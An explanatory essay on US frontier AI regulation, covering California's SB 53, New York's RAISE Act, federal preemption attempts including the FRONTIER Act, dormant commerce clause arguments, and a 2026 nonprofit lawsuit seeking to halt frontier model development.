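States have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that copied industry practice became law. Anthropic said California's SB 53 made mandatory the kind of transparency that it and other labs already practiced voluntarily. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with rules close to California's. New York will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

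Federal officials have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the order assumes a power the president lacks, because state law gives way to the Constitution or an act of Congress, not to a president's policy.

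Congress can override state AI laws. According to Roll Call (2026), a June 2026 draft from the FRONTIER Act's main sponsors would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, including the California training data law that xAI is challenging. The FRONTIER Act itself would stop states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but states would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI. The sponsors' summary gives no end date for this override. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the override in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

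Anthropic says Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. *Slaughter* adds another reason for caution. Once the states had lost their own safety laws, a president could appoint regulators who would never issue an emergency order. The states could still sue for the federal penalties, but they could not order a model offline.

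Companies can challenge state laws even if Congress does nothing. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively, a rule called the *dormant commerce clause*. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in tight cages, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Farmers could keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there.

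The argument against state AI laws is weak for chatbots because, as Harvard Law Review notes, online services can now identify users' locations and adapt to each state's rules. The argument is stronger for training, because a developer can't easily train one model for New York and another for Ohio. A memo published by American Innovators Network, *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, gives the example of a North Dakota law on how developers anywhere build AI, which would be vulnerable if the work had little effect in North Dakota. The memo also argues that a state law is at greater risk if a company cannot avoid it by leaving the state's market. That would apply to a developer of open-weight models, which cannot keep them out of any state.

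SB 53 is much easier to defend than the imagined North Dakota law. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California is mostly regulating companies based in the state, and publishing a safety plan is a small burden for them. A California ban on training above a certain size would be harder to defend if it applied to a data center in Texas.

### A lawsuit to halt development

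Some opponents of frontier AI have asked a court to act without waiting for legislators. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

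California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. It suits the nonprofits because a practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, and a judge can order a company to stop. Some California courts decide what is unfair by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. The executives' warnings would help show harm, but the companies would point to their models' medical and scientific benefits.

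The nonprofits must first show that they may sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it spent resources countering a practice that threatened its mission. Federal courts are stricter, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a group cannot create a right to sue by spending money to oppose something. The companies therefore have good reason to prefer federal court.

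The judge may also think the question belongs to legislators. California courts have declined to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy, and the companies can say that the state chose to require disclosure when it passed SB 53. The nonprofits can reply that failing to ban something is different from permitting it, a distinction the California Supreme Court drew in 1999. Even if the nonprofits won that argument, the judge would have to define "most advanced", supervise five companies and explain why developers outside the lawsuit could carry on. The companies would also raise a First Amendment defense.

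In 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria, which University of California scientists hoped would protect crops from frost. An appeals court upheld the block on the test the next year, and the test went ahead in 1987. The plaintiffs won because a federal agency had approved the test without the environmental review that a statute required. No statute requires a similar review before a private company trains an AI model.

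The nonprofits would have a better chance with a narrower request. They could ask a judge to stop a company from releasing a model in breach of the safety plan it published under SB 53. The judge would then be enforcing the company's own promise instead of setting national AI policy. The company would reply that only California's attorney general may seek SB 53's penalties.
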